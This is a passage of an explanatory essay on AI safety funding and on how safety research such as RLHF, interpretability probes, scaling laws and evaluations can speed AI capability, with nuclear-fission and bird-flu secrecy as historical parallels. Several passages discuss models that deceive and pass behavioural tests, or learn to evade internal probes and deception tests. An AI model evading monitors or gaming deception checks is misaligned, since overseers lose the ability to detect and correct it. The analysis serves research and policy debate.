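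Companies can help with this cost, but they decide which research to support and how. In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered grants of up to $50,000 for safety research (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The grants are credits on Tinker, the company's platform for training models, and support only work on models whose parameters anyone can download. One suggested topic is whether training can improve a model's skill at defending computers while barely improving its skill at attacking them. That would be valuable to know, and some of the research might never happen without the credits, but they wouldn't help a sociologist who wants to interview engineers about why they ignore safety warnings.

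Industry influences academic research through much more than grants. In Birhane and colleagues' sample of papers, the share with an author from a big technology company rose from 13 per cent in 2008 and 2009 to 47 per cent in 2018 and 2019. Academics already prized performance, so this rise doesn't prove that companies pushed the field towards it. But a student who hopes to work with such a company, and needs its computers for her experiments, will hesitate to choose a topic that might embarrass it.

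New philanthropic money could ease these constraints. Astral Codex Ten describes Project Tailwind, in which Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) offers new technical safety groups up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. Few university laboratories could afford the $3 million search for a rare failure, but a group with $20 million could.

### Why China has few independent safety groups

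In China, philanthropy plays almost no part in funding AI safety. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese groups that work on AI safety independently of the state have "basically no money", and a graduate who worries about AI is expected to get a "real" job eventually.

China and the United States differ much more in charitable giving than in billionaire wealth. ChinaTalk cites Forbes's count of 539 billionaires in China, worth $2.2 trillion, and 989 in the United States, worth $8.4 trillion, or nearly four times as much. Americans gave $557 billion to charity in 2023, about 27 times the $21 billion that Chinese charities received.

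Chinese law accounts for part of the difference. The 2016 Charity Law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and it places charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. According to ChinaTalk, the government wanted private money to help deliver services it had approved, such as schools and poverty relief, and didn't want charities to set their own political agenda. Another law from the same year requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and has the public-security authorities supervise them. Within a few years, many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80 to 90 per cent of their money from abroad to getting that share domestically.

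Companies also supplied 77 per cent of Chinese donations in 2023, but only 7 per cent of American ones. A company that depends on the government's goodwill has little reason to fund a group that might criticise official policy. Health received 37 per cent of Chinese donations and education 25 per cent. Scientific research, which could in principle include AI safety, received around 10 per cent.

The state therefore pays for most of the safety work, through institutions that also do other work. Shanghai AI Lab, the most active, accounts for about one in ten papers in a database of Chinese research on frontier AI safety, but it also builds its own language models. China's counterpart to the British institute began in February 2025 as a network of people employed elsewhere, with no staff or budget of its own. Some private companies sell safety services, but in China too, few customers are likely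 to pay to protect people other than themselves.

Chinese safety research still competes with capability work despite public funding, often for the same institution's budget. State bodies do have one advantage, since the head of Shanghai AI Lab also leads a national working group on AI safety standards and can turn research into rules. But very few jobs in China let someone spend years on an idea that neither the government nor any AI company thinks important, as an American graduate can at a small nonprofit.

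ChinaTalk concludes that the main obstacle to AI safety work in China is a lack of money, not ideology. The two are hard to separate, because the rules that keep money away reflect the Party's views about who should set priorities. If Beijing relaxed those rules and donors still ignored AI safety, the funding explanation would look much weaker.

### Safety money from AI companies

Western safety groups have more freedom, but their money increasingly comes from the companies they are meant to scrutinise. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public-benefit fund, and matches employees' gifts of shares with its own. NPR puts the holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees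 at an estimated $232 billion.

Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that this is a projection, not a commitment. Most of the money would go to other causes, since Anthropic's staff also hear from poverty and animal welfare charities. But if safety received 5 per cent, it would gain $2 billion a year, at least three times what Western donors give it now.

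The money will take time to arrive. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL. The field may also struggle to spend so much well. Leicht warns in *The Flood* that only a few advocacy groups in Washington are ready to receive large gifts. Giving them most of the money could provoke a political backlash, and candidates might avoid the subject altogether.

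The source of the money also creates a conflict of interest. If a safety group publishes evidence that Anthropic's models are dangerous, the share price may fall, which would reduce the value of future donations to the group. Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated OpenAI's systems in 2026, depends on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Its criticism of OpenAI shows that a group with this kind of funding can be frank about an AI company. But Coefficient's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic, so an equally critical report on Anthropic would be a better test of that frankness. The couple moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it personally, but the nonprofit's budget still depends on the share price for as long as it keeps the shares.

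Journalists who cover these donations may also rely on the same funders. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* discloses that Coefficient is the publication's main funder.

*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), a list of questions for a meeting on AI safety strategy, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose 80 per cent of their value within two years. One commenter reported that Anthropic's model Claude estimated the chance at 10 per cent, and said their own guess would have been higher. These are only informal guesses, but Anthropic's value rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $1.5 trillion in November, so an 80 per cent fall would take it to $300 billion, not far below its February value.

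The founders' pledge would then be worth about $22 billion, still many times what donors now give to AI safety in a year. Groups that have already hired people expecting more money are in greater danger. Suppose a safety group spends $20 million a year and gets $14 million of it from donors whose wealth is in AI shares. If those donors cut their gifts by 80 per cent, the group is left with $8.8 million and has to dismiss more than half its staff. Chen suspects that other major safety funders also have much of their wealth in AI, in which case the group couldn't easily replace the money.

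How much this would matter depends on why the shares fell. One of Chen's commenters suggests that safety funding would then be much less valuable, which makes sense if the shares fell because AI had stopped improving. But they could also fall because a serious accident frightened customers away, or because a less careful rival had built a better model. In either of those cases, safety groups would lose most of their money when their work was most needed.

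## How can research meant to make AI safer also make it more capable or more dangerous?

When companies use safety research to build more capable systems, the damage depends on how much a finding adds to capability and how much earlier it arrives because of the safety work. Suppose a technique makes AI progress 10 per cent faster, and a safety team finds it a year before anyone else would have. By the end of that year, progress is about five weeks further ahead than it would have been. If others would have found the technique only a month later, the lead is three days.

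### From human feedback to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began partly as safety research and became part of a hugely successful product. Before it, training by trial and error worked best where researchers could write down a score for the system to maximise, such as the points in a video game. Nobody knows how to write a good score for cleaning a table, and a robot with a crude one might learn to push the dirt out of sight. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used people's judgements instead of a written score. They hoped to reduce the mismatch between what people want and what AI systems pursue, but they also wrote that a solution "could increase the reach of machine learning more broadly".

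In their method, a person watches two clips of a simulated robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A program called a reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

When two behaviours have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50 per cent chance that a person will prefer either one, and a one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring behaviour to 73 per cent. The model adjusts its scores to fit people's choices, while the robot learns to behave in ways that earn high scores. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. On some tasks, the system learned better from people's choices than from the task's true score, so the method's value for capability was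 visible from the start.

OpenAI later applied the method to its language model GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word on web pages and often ignored what users asked for. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's own (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They trained GPT-3 to imitate the written answers, trained a reward model on the rankings, and trained GPT-3 again to earn high scores from the reward model. They called the result InstructGPT.

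People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, people preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3, yet this training improved OpenAI's product more than making the model a hundred times larger would have. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models.

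InstructGPT was also safer in some ways. When its answers should have come only from a supplied text, it made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. But a model that follows instructions better also follows harmful ones better. When explicitly asked for toxic language, InstructGPT gave much more toxic answers than GPT-3 did.

The preference scores overstate the gain in raw ability, since a small model that people prefer to a large one doesn't necessarily know more or reason better. RLHF mainly made abilities that GPT-3 already had much easier to use. It also lowered the model's results on several standard language tests, though the team recovered most of the loss by mixing some pretraining back in.

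In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. ChatGPT was free, answered follow-up questions and rejected inappropriate requests. It soon had an enormous number of users, and safety researchers began to argue about how much of its success was due to their work.

### Did RLHF bring dangerous AI closer?

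Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argues that researchers needed a simple version of RLHF before they could study its failures or build better methods with the same machinery, such as having AI systems debate each other. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He also thinks RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at first, because imitating good answers works nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted it anyway once it mattered. His "wild" guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

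Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had advanced capability research as much as about $10 billion of investment would have. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved and ChatGPT was easier to use than anything before it. He thought the public had underestimated language models and would soon have noticed their progress anyway.

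Christiano and Habryka were closer than they first seemed, because Habryka was comparing his $10 billion with a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano estimated that AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which makes RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks by his numbers, though none of these figures is based on a measurement.

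In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot became hostile to some users. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it on sample conversations without RLHF. Habryka saw this as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF wasn't commercially viable. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. One case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. But it suggests that RLHF may be commercially valuable less because it produces good answers than because it prevents terrible ones, which is also what makes it a safety method.

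Habryka also pointed out a tension in the defence of RLHF, since the people who said it would have been developed anyway also said that their own work on it had made a difference. If companies would soon have developed it, having it early did less good as well as less harm. Christiano answers that an early start let researchers move on to harder problems before RLHF was worth much money. But he concedes that most of the follow-up methods didn't work well with GPT-3, and that he misjudged the size of model they needed by a factor of about 100. This weakens his case more than the dispute over weeks does, because the follow-up work was one of his main reasons for starting early.

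Looking only at a few weeks' difference in timing also leaves out much of what worried Habryka, which was that ChatGPT would draw more companies into the race. The race models generally support his worry, since extra competitors usually make everyone in them less careful. Christiano expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, and he thinks that holding progress back now would lead to faster, more abrupt progress later. If so, speeding up progress by a week in 2022 did less harm than speeding it up by a week just before the first truly dangerous system would.

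### Better diagnosis and better designs

Interpretability can improve capability by showing engineers what a good model does, so they can build it into a new design. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that copy patterns. If a text mentions "Harry Potter" and "Harry" appears again, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely to come next. Olsson and colleagues argued that this copying explains most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

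In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used that finding to improve state space models, a rival to the transformer design behind most language models. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to compare each word with others in the text, so doubling the text's length roughly quadruples the computation for attention. State space models read words in order and carry forward a running summary, which takes less computation for long texts. But they were worse at language, and Fu and colleagues wanted to know why.

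Fu and colleagues gave each design two small puzzles. In the first, the model had to recall which symbol had followed a special marker earlier in a sequence, as an induction head would. In the second, it had to recall which value went with which key. The older state space models failed, so the researchers designed a new layer, H3, that could do both. One part of H3 stores recent symbols, and another keeps information for the rest of the sequence. H3 multiplies the output of each part by a signal computed from the input, so a value passes only when its key matches.

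| Design | Marker puzzle, correct | Key puzzle, correct | Perplexity on web text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D, an older state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, another older one | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not reported | not reported | 19.6 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. H3's perplexity was nearly as low as the transformer's, and the mixed design's was lower. At a larger size, the mixed design produced text 2.4 times as fast as the transformer. These gains in capability have a traceable link to interpretability research.

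It is harder to say how much that link sped up the gain. The key puzzle came from other research, and engineers could have found the weakness by testing state space models on it without knowing about induction heads. They might also have tried adding attention layers simply because attention worked. The finding about induction heads probably saved them some searching, but nobody has shown that it saved years.

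In *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn argues that most interpretability work helps alignment more than capability. Developers can switch off a model as soon as a tool reveals dangerous plans inside it, he reasons, whereas capability researchers still have to turn what they learn into an improvement. Capability researchers can also try a hundred changes and keep whichever works, without understanding any of them. Safety researchers can't rely on trial and error to remove deception, because a deceptive model may pass every behavioural test. Hobbhahn accepts that there are exceptions, including cases where people learn enough to improve a system but not enough to know why it improved.

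Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, is less optimistic. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he supports the research and guesses that it wasn't yet close to a major capability gain. But he expects that if it ever succeeds enough to matter for safety, it will produce serious capability improvements first. One commenter knew of only two papers in which interpretability had improved language models, both from the same laboratory, but noted that trial and error becomes more expensive as models grow, which could make companies more interested in understanding them. Hobbhahn's argument may therefore have been more accurate for the small models of 2022 than it will be for later ones.

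Better understanding of models can be misused even if it never improves them, because someone who knows how a safeguard works may find it easier to remove.

### Training on what happens inside a model

Some researchers now use interpretability to train models as well as to examine them. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), all at the interpretability company Goodfire, used it to reduce hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact. They used probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity and estimate, for example, the chance that a claim is false.

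Their system uses probes to find factual claims in an answer and pick out the doubtful ones. It then prompts the model to keep, withdraw or correct each one. Other probes grade the response, and those grades are the reward in training. The team built the probes from examples labeled by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly with web search. After that, a probe could grade each response for about one ninetieth of the cost of the larger model.

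The hallucination rate fell by 58 per cent when the team ran the trained model together with its probes and picked the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only 10 points of this came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The model's scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

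Companies could use the same approach for purposes unrelated to safety. Prasad and colleagues present it as a way to train models on any task where checking the result takes a lot of time or money, as long as the model's internal activity already contains the relevant information. Capability researchers also work on tasks that are hard to check. Business strategies, for example, are harder to grade than solutions to equations, so a probe that could identify good ones with little compute would be very valuable. Prasad and colleagues tested the method only on hallucinations, so how far it extends is still unknown.

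*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses interpretability at more points in training. It combines several kinds of tools with interventions such as removing unwanted examples, or parts of them, from the data, adjusting the reward, and steering the model's internal activity. A developer could use these methods to stop a model from flattering its users or to make the model more addictive.

Some safety researchers object to using probes of a model's internal activity to train it, because the model might learn to evade the probes instead of behaving better, and its developers would then lose a way to detect deception. Prasad and colleagues partly address this by running the reward probes on a copy of the original model, so the model in training can't raise its reward merely by changing its own internal activity. It could still learn to write text that misleads the probes.

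*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) tested whether training a model on signals from a probe, which reads the model's internal activity, ruins the probe. Probes could still detect toxic language after the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Training on single examples made some toxicity harder to detect, although retraining the probe helped. Training with probes reduced toxicity no more than ordinary training did, and the results were noisy. This kind of training therefore doesn't always ruin a probe, but the experiment didn't test deception, where a failure would matter much more.

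Interpretability tools may also be reliable enough for capability work but not for safety work. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reproduced Anthropic's basic results on finding and steering concepts inside a model, but found problems when testing them more widely. For example, some features respond to unrelated words, as the title suggests. A tool that works nine times out of ten can help an engineer who wants better answers on average, but if a safety team relies on it to catch plans for sabotage, one miss could be catastrophic. This weakens Hobbhahn's argument, since capability researchers may benefit from interpretability long before safety researchers can depend on it.

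### General theories of learning

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, and colleagues at OpenAI published a theory-like finding with very large practical consequences. They showed that a language model's error falls smoothly as its developers use more computing power, data and parameters. If the other two keep pace, the error L depends on the computing power C roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05).

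Every tenfold increase in computing cuts the error by about 11 per cent. Engineers call such a rule a scaling law. If training runs costing $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million give errors of 4.0, 3.57 and 3.18, the rule predicts about 2.83 for $10 million and 2.52 for $100 million. A company can therefore estimate what a huge run will achieve before paying for it.

Scaling laws made large investments in AI less risky by forecasting that bigger models would keep improving. They also gave people who worry about AI some warning of how fast it might improve. But the laws predict a model's average error in guessing the next word, which is a poor guide to when it will learn to do something dangerous, such as finding flaws in software. The laws were more useful for capability work than for safety work, because investors needed to know only that bigger models would keep getting better, while safety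 researchers needed to know what they would get better at.

Scaling laws might have had much the same effect without the 2020 paper by Kaplan and his colleagues, because researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had reported similar patterns in 2017. The success of GPT-3, which OpenAI also released in 2020, would have encouraged investors to pay for larger models even without a formula for predicting their performance. The paper probably brought forward some large training runs, but it didn't cause all the spending that followed.

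Researchers disagree about whether a deeper theory of learning would favour safety. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) studies two puzzling patterns in how models learn. In grokking, a model answers every training question correctly but does no better than chance on new ones until, much later, it suddenly gets those right too. In double descent, performance on new questions improves, worsens, then improves again. The paper suggests that both happen when a model learns a fast but unreliable way of answering before a slower and better one.

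Such a theory might one day help predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. It might also help engineers develop useful abilities sooner. Davies and colleagues call this "a major drawback", but they see a case for pursuing the theory anyway, because people can probably build human-level AI without understanding it much better than they do now, whereas making it safe will probably require a robust theory. They admit that this argument is speculative.

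In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call for a theory that does for AI what physics does for engineering. They expect it to make training faster and cheaper and to help with oversight and regulation. Their examples of practical benefits are already in use. Companies use scaling laws to decide how to use their computing power, and engineers can find good training settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one. The safety benefits are mostly still hopes, such as giving regulators the clear descriptions they would need.

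The 2026 paper shows a gap in the argument that safety needs theory more than capability does, though it doesn't refute the argument. Even if a theory is essential for safety and only helpful for capability, it can still help capability first. If each year of theoretical progress cuts training costs by 10 per cent, but a useful safety guarantee takes 15 years of progress, the theory will speed up capability long before it makes anything safe. The case for funding theory is stronger for questions tied closely to safety, such as when a model that behaves well in training will behave badly afterwards.

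### Tests that become targets

A safety test can also show developers what to improve. For instance, InstructGPT's developers reported that it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions meant to expose false beliefs. Prasad and colleagues trained their model on questions from a collection of about 20,000 that other researchers had assembled to study hallucination detection. Both efforts had a worthwhile goal, because people want models to be truthful.

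Tests of dangerous abilities are more troublesome. To learn whether an AI system could escape human control, an evaluator might measure how long it can work on a software project without help. Customers want that same ability. A company can use a good test to find training methods that raise the score, then use a high score in its advertising.

A new test speeds up AI development only if it measures something companies couldn't measure before, and they already have plenty of commercial tests. Going without tests would also be dangerous, because a company can't decide to delay a risky model if it doesn't know what the model can do. It is easier to justify testing whether a system hides its mistakes than testing how much work it can do alone, because hiding mistakes is a fault developers should remove, while a test of independent work gives them a goal they might pursue for profit.

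### Safeguards that make people bolder

A good safeguard can lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Suppose releasing a model has a 3 per cent chance of causing a serious accident without the safeguard and a 1 per cent chance with it. The safeguard lowers the risk by two percentage points if the company would have released the model anyway. But if the company would have held the model back, the safeguard raises the risk by one point, although the public also gets the model's benefits.

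In September 2026, OpenAI halted training of its most capable models, then resumed after repairing flaws that let AI agents reach the internet. If training would otherwise have stayed paused for months, the repairs sped up capability work. But a company losing ground to its rivals every week might have restarted without the repairs, in which case they made everyone safer. Outsiders can't observe what OpenAI would have done otherwise, so they can't tell how much the repairs sped up capability work and how much they improved safety.

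Risk compensation, which means taking more risk because protection has improved, works similarly. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to new car-safety rules by driving more dangerously, which offset the lives the rules would have saved. Many later studies found a much smaller effect. In Gan's model, AI companies also offset only part of a safety improvement, about a quarter, by speeding up.

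A safeguard that covers only the harms a company worries about can leave the public less safe than before. Suppose each new model has a 2 per cent chance of embarrassing its maker and a 0.1 per cent chance of helping someone attack the public. A filter halves the first risk but leaves the second unchanged. If the company responds by releasing twice as many models, its risk of embarrassment returns to about where it started, while the public's risk doubles. A safeguard against the worst harms can't backfire in this way, which is a good reason to fund work on such safeguards even when customers won't pay for it.

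Critics of RLHF also complain that it hides problems by teaching models to look well behaved. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF and study those. He also doubts that companies would look for deeper solutions without RLHF, since they have plenty of cruder ways to cover up faults. He is probably right about companies, but customers and politicians see only the finished product, and a polite chatbot may reassure them more than it should.

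### Safety that only careful companies buy

A safety method can make the world more dangerous if it makes models perform worse and only careful companies use it. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss of performance an "alignment tax", and they warn that a high one would push customers towards models that are more capable but less aligned. For example, suppose a careful company serves 60 per cent of customers and a careless one serves the rest. If the careful company served the whole market for a year, the chance of a serious accident would be 1 per cent; for the careless company, it would be 5 per cent. The average risk, weighted by market share, is 2.6 per cent. A new method then halves the careful company's risk but makes its models slower, so its share of customers falls to 30 per cent. The average risk rises to 3.65 per cent because more customers now use the careless company's models.

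A company that uses a safety method can lose customers to a careless competitor unless the method has few drawbacks, customers are loyal, or the competitor has to use it too. RLHF easily met the first condition because it made models more useful and researchers removed most of its drawbacks, but the added usefulness also advanced capability. Without a rule requiring safety methods, the ones that spread most easily are those that improve a product, and these are also the most likely to speed up the AI race.

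One commenter on Soares's essay hoped for a "negative alignment tax", meaning that aligned systems would improve faster than others and let careful developers take the lead. The commenter added that those developers would then have to handle the responsibilities of being ahead. Their lead would last only until rivals copied the method, perhaps without the part that improves safety.

### Automating safety research

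By August 2026, AI systems could do a growing share of research, including research on safety. An automated safety researcher might propose a way to reduce deception, write the code, run the experiment, measure the result and use it to choose the next attempt. If developers replaced the measure of deception with a measure of speed or reasoning, much of the same system would become an automated capability researcher. Its most valuable abilities, such as planning experiments and finding errors in code, would not need to change.

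Automation may also speed up capability research before safety research, because capability results are easier to measure. An AI agent that tries to make training cheaper can check whether the cost fell. One that tries to prevent deception may instead learn to produce models that pass its deception test. People would have to check its work carefully, and the time this takes would limit how much automation can speed up safety research. Another disadvantage, according to Hobbhahn, is that automating alignment research requires models that are already quite capable, while interpretability tools can work on models of any size.

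The best argument for automating safety research is that companies will automate capability research anyway, because it is so profitable, and safety researchers who don't automate their own work will fall behind. Ten safety researchers with a thousand capable AI agents could test far more ideas than they could alone. This argument is persuasive when a safety team adapts a system its company has already built, but much less so when the team invents a better way to automate research and gives it to colleagues who work on capability.

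Anthropic's compute figures for July 2026 support a cautious version of this reply. Safety received about 12 per cent of the compute for AI-driven research, twice its share of the compute for all AI research at the company. But other work still received about seven times as much of the AI-driven compute as safety did. If a safety team made the whole system 10 per cent more productive, most of the extra research would go to capability unless the company also changed how it divided its compute.

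## What do nuclear physics and biology show about dual-use knowledge?

Physicists and biologists faced the problem of dual-use knowledge long before AI researchers did. In 1939 a few physicists tried and failed to stop colleagues from publishing work on nuclear fission. A year later, American physicists began withholding their results, which may have helped keep Germany from building a working reactor.

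### The fission secret

In fission, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases energy. If each split also frees enough neutrons to split other nuclei, it starts a chain reaction, which could be used in a power plant or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists responded coolly, according to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). They thought Szilard's chain reaction was unworkable, and because he had patented his ideas, they suspected that he wanted money.

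News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi wanted to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, which he considered unlikely, while Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and take precautions.

In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same problem. He said physicists might need to stop publishing, and he would cable if they agreed to. No cable came, and in March the French team published its finding that fission does release neutrons. The Columbia group had reached the same result, and Szilard and Edward Teller had just persuaded Fermi to delay its publication.

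At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a better plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would get copies. Leading British physicists and Niels Bohr agreed to help, although Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion.

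Joliot refused because he believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual agreement. If rivals published first, his team might also struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which he expected long before any bomb. He thought copies of the papers would reach Germany anyway, and an American news service had wrongly reported that a team in Washington had already made the French discovery. In April his team published an estimate that each fission frees three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research.

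Joliot's decision was reasonable given what he knew. He would have lost credit and funding by keeping quiet, and he couldn't check whether others were doing the same. As far as he knew, the plan came from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. Weart thinks the French might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. As in the race models, each side's restraint depended on expecting the other to hold back too.

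Szilard kept pushing for secrecy. He withheld a paper of his own on nuclear reactors and asked the American government for money to compensate young physicists, whose careers would suffer if they couldn't publish. The government left the matter to the physicists. In spring 1940 Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that engineers could use it in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but agreed when George Pegram, a senior colleague, made the same request.

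Then in June two physicists at Berkeley published a finding that pointed towards plutonium, a second route to a bomb. They hadn't noticed the connection to a bomb. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee, which would decide whether to withhold them. He said he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks, the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

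Breit's plan let scientists keep more of the credit for a discovery than staying silent would have, but the war was probably a bigger reason they accepted it. France was falling to Germany, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. However, a reactor is a long way from a bomb, and Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt the huge industrial effort that a bomb required. The secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who noticed that prominent American names had vanished from the journals and guessed why.

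After World War II, former members of the American bomb project argued that there was "no secret to be kept", according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, with help from spies. Secrecy delayed the spread of the knowledge by a few years at most, though a delay of that length is significant in wartime.

### Making bird flu more contagious

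By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin wanted to know whether it could become more contagious. With American government funding, each team made a version that could spread through the air between laboratory mammals. They hoped their results would help health officials watch for similar changes in wild viruses and prepare vaccines earlier. Critics feared that the research could lead to a pandemic through a laboratory accident or a terrorist attack.

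In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the findings without the details needed to repeat the work. The next month, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they eventually extended to a year. Officials found no workable way to give the details only to scientists who needed them. In March 2012, after reviewing revised papers and new information, the board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within three months.

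The board became involved only after the teams had created the viruses, so it could at most limit who learned how to make them. A review before the experiments could also have prevented the risk of an accident.

The researchers also had far more to gain than the people they put at risk. A paper in *Science* or *Nature* can help a virologist win grants for years. An experiment with a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a pandemic that would kill 10 million people would cause 100 deaths on average, almost all among people who had no say in it. Those people might also benefit from a better vaccine, so the experiment could still be worth doing. But the scientists proposing it and the agency funding it have little reason to count those deaths in full, so, like an AI company, they have only a weak incentive to be careful.

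### Who decides what is too dangerous?

In 2012, the US government introduced rules for reviewing research with certain dangerous pathogens. In 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories involving anthrax and flu, it stopped new funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted that pause in 2017 and began reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them.

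In May 2024 the government announced a broader policy that was due to take effect a year later. President Trump ordered a replacement the day before it took effect. His executive order of May 2025 gave officials 120 days to write new rules and required agencies in the meantime to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists two notices from 2025 that put the order into practice at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research.

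The new rules took more than 14 months. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that the potential benefits of some research clearly do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do it anywhere. It bans federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society and that either seek certain dangerous results or have a substantial risk of producing them. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomes the ban in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* and says it covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

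Borderline projects can still get funding after an independent review, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. This penalty gives universities a strong reason to check risky proposals, but it may also lead them to reject useful ones. Lead researchers have to keep assessing whether the policy covers their work, even though finding that it does could end their projects.

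The American Society for Microbiology objects that the banned categories are too broad and that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer would rather invest in safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Safer facilities would reduce accidents, but they wouldn't stop someone from misusing a published method.

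The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026 and applies only to federally supported research. Stopping everyone in the United States from doing such work would require legislation, according to the policy text quoted in a newsletter that the law firm Jones Day (2026) published that month.

### A drug-discovery program in reverse

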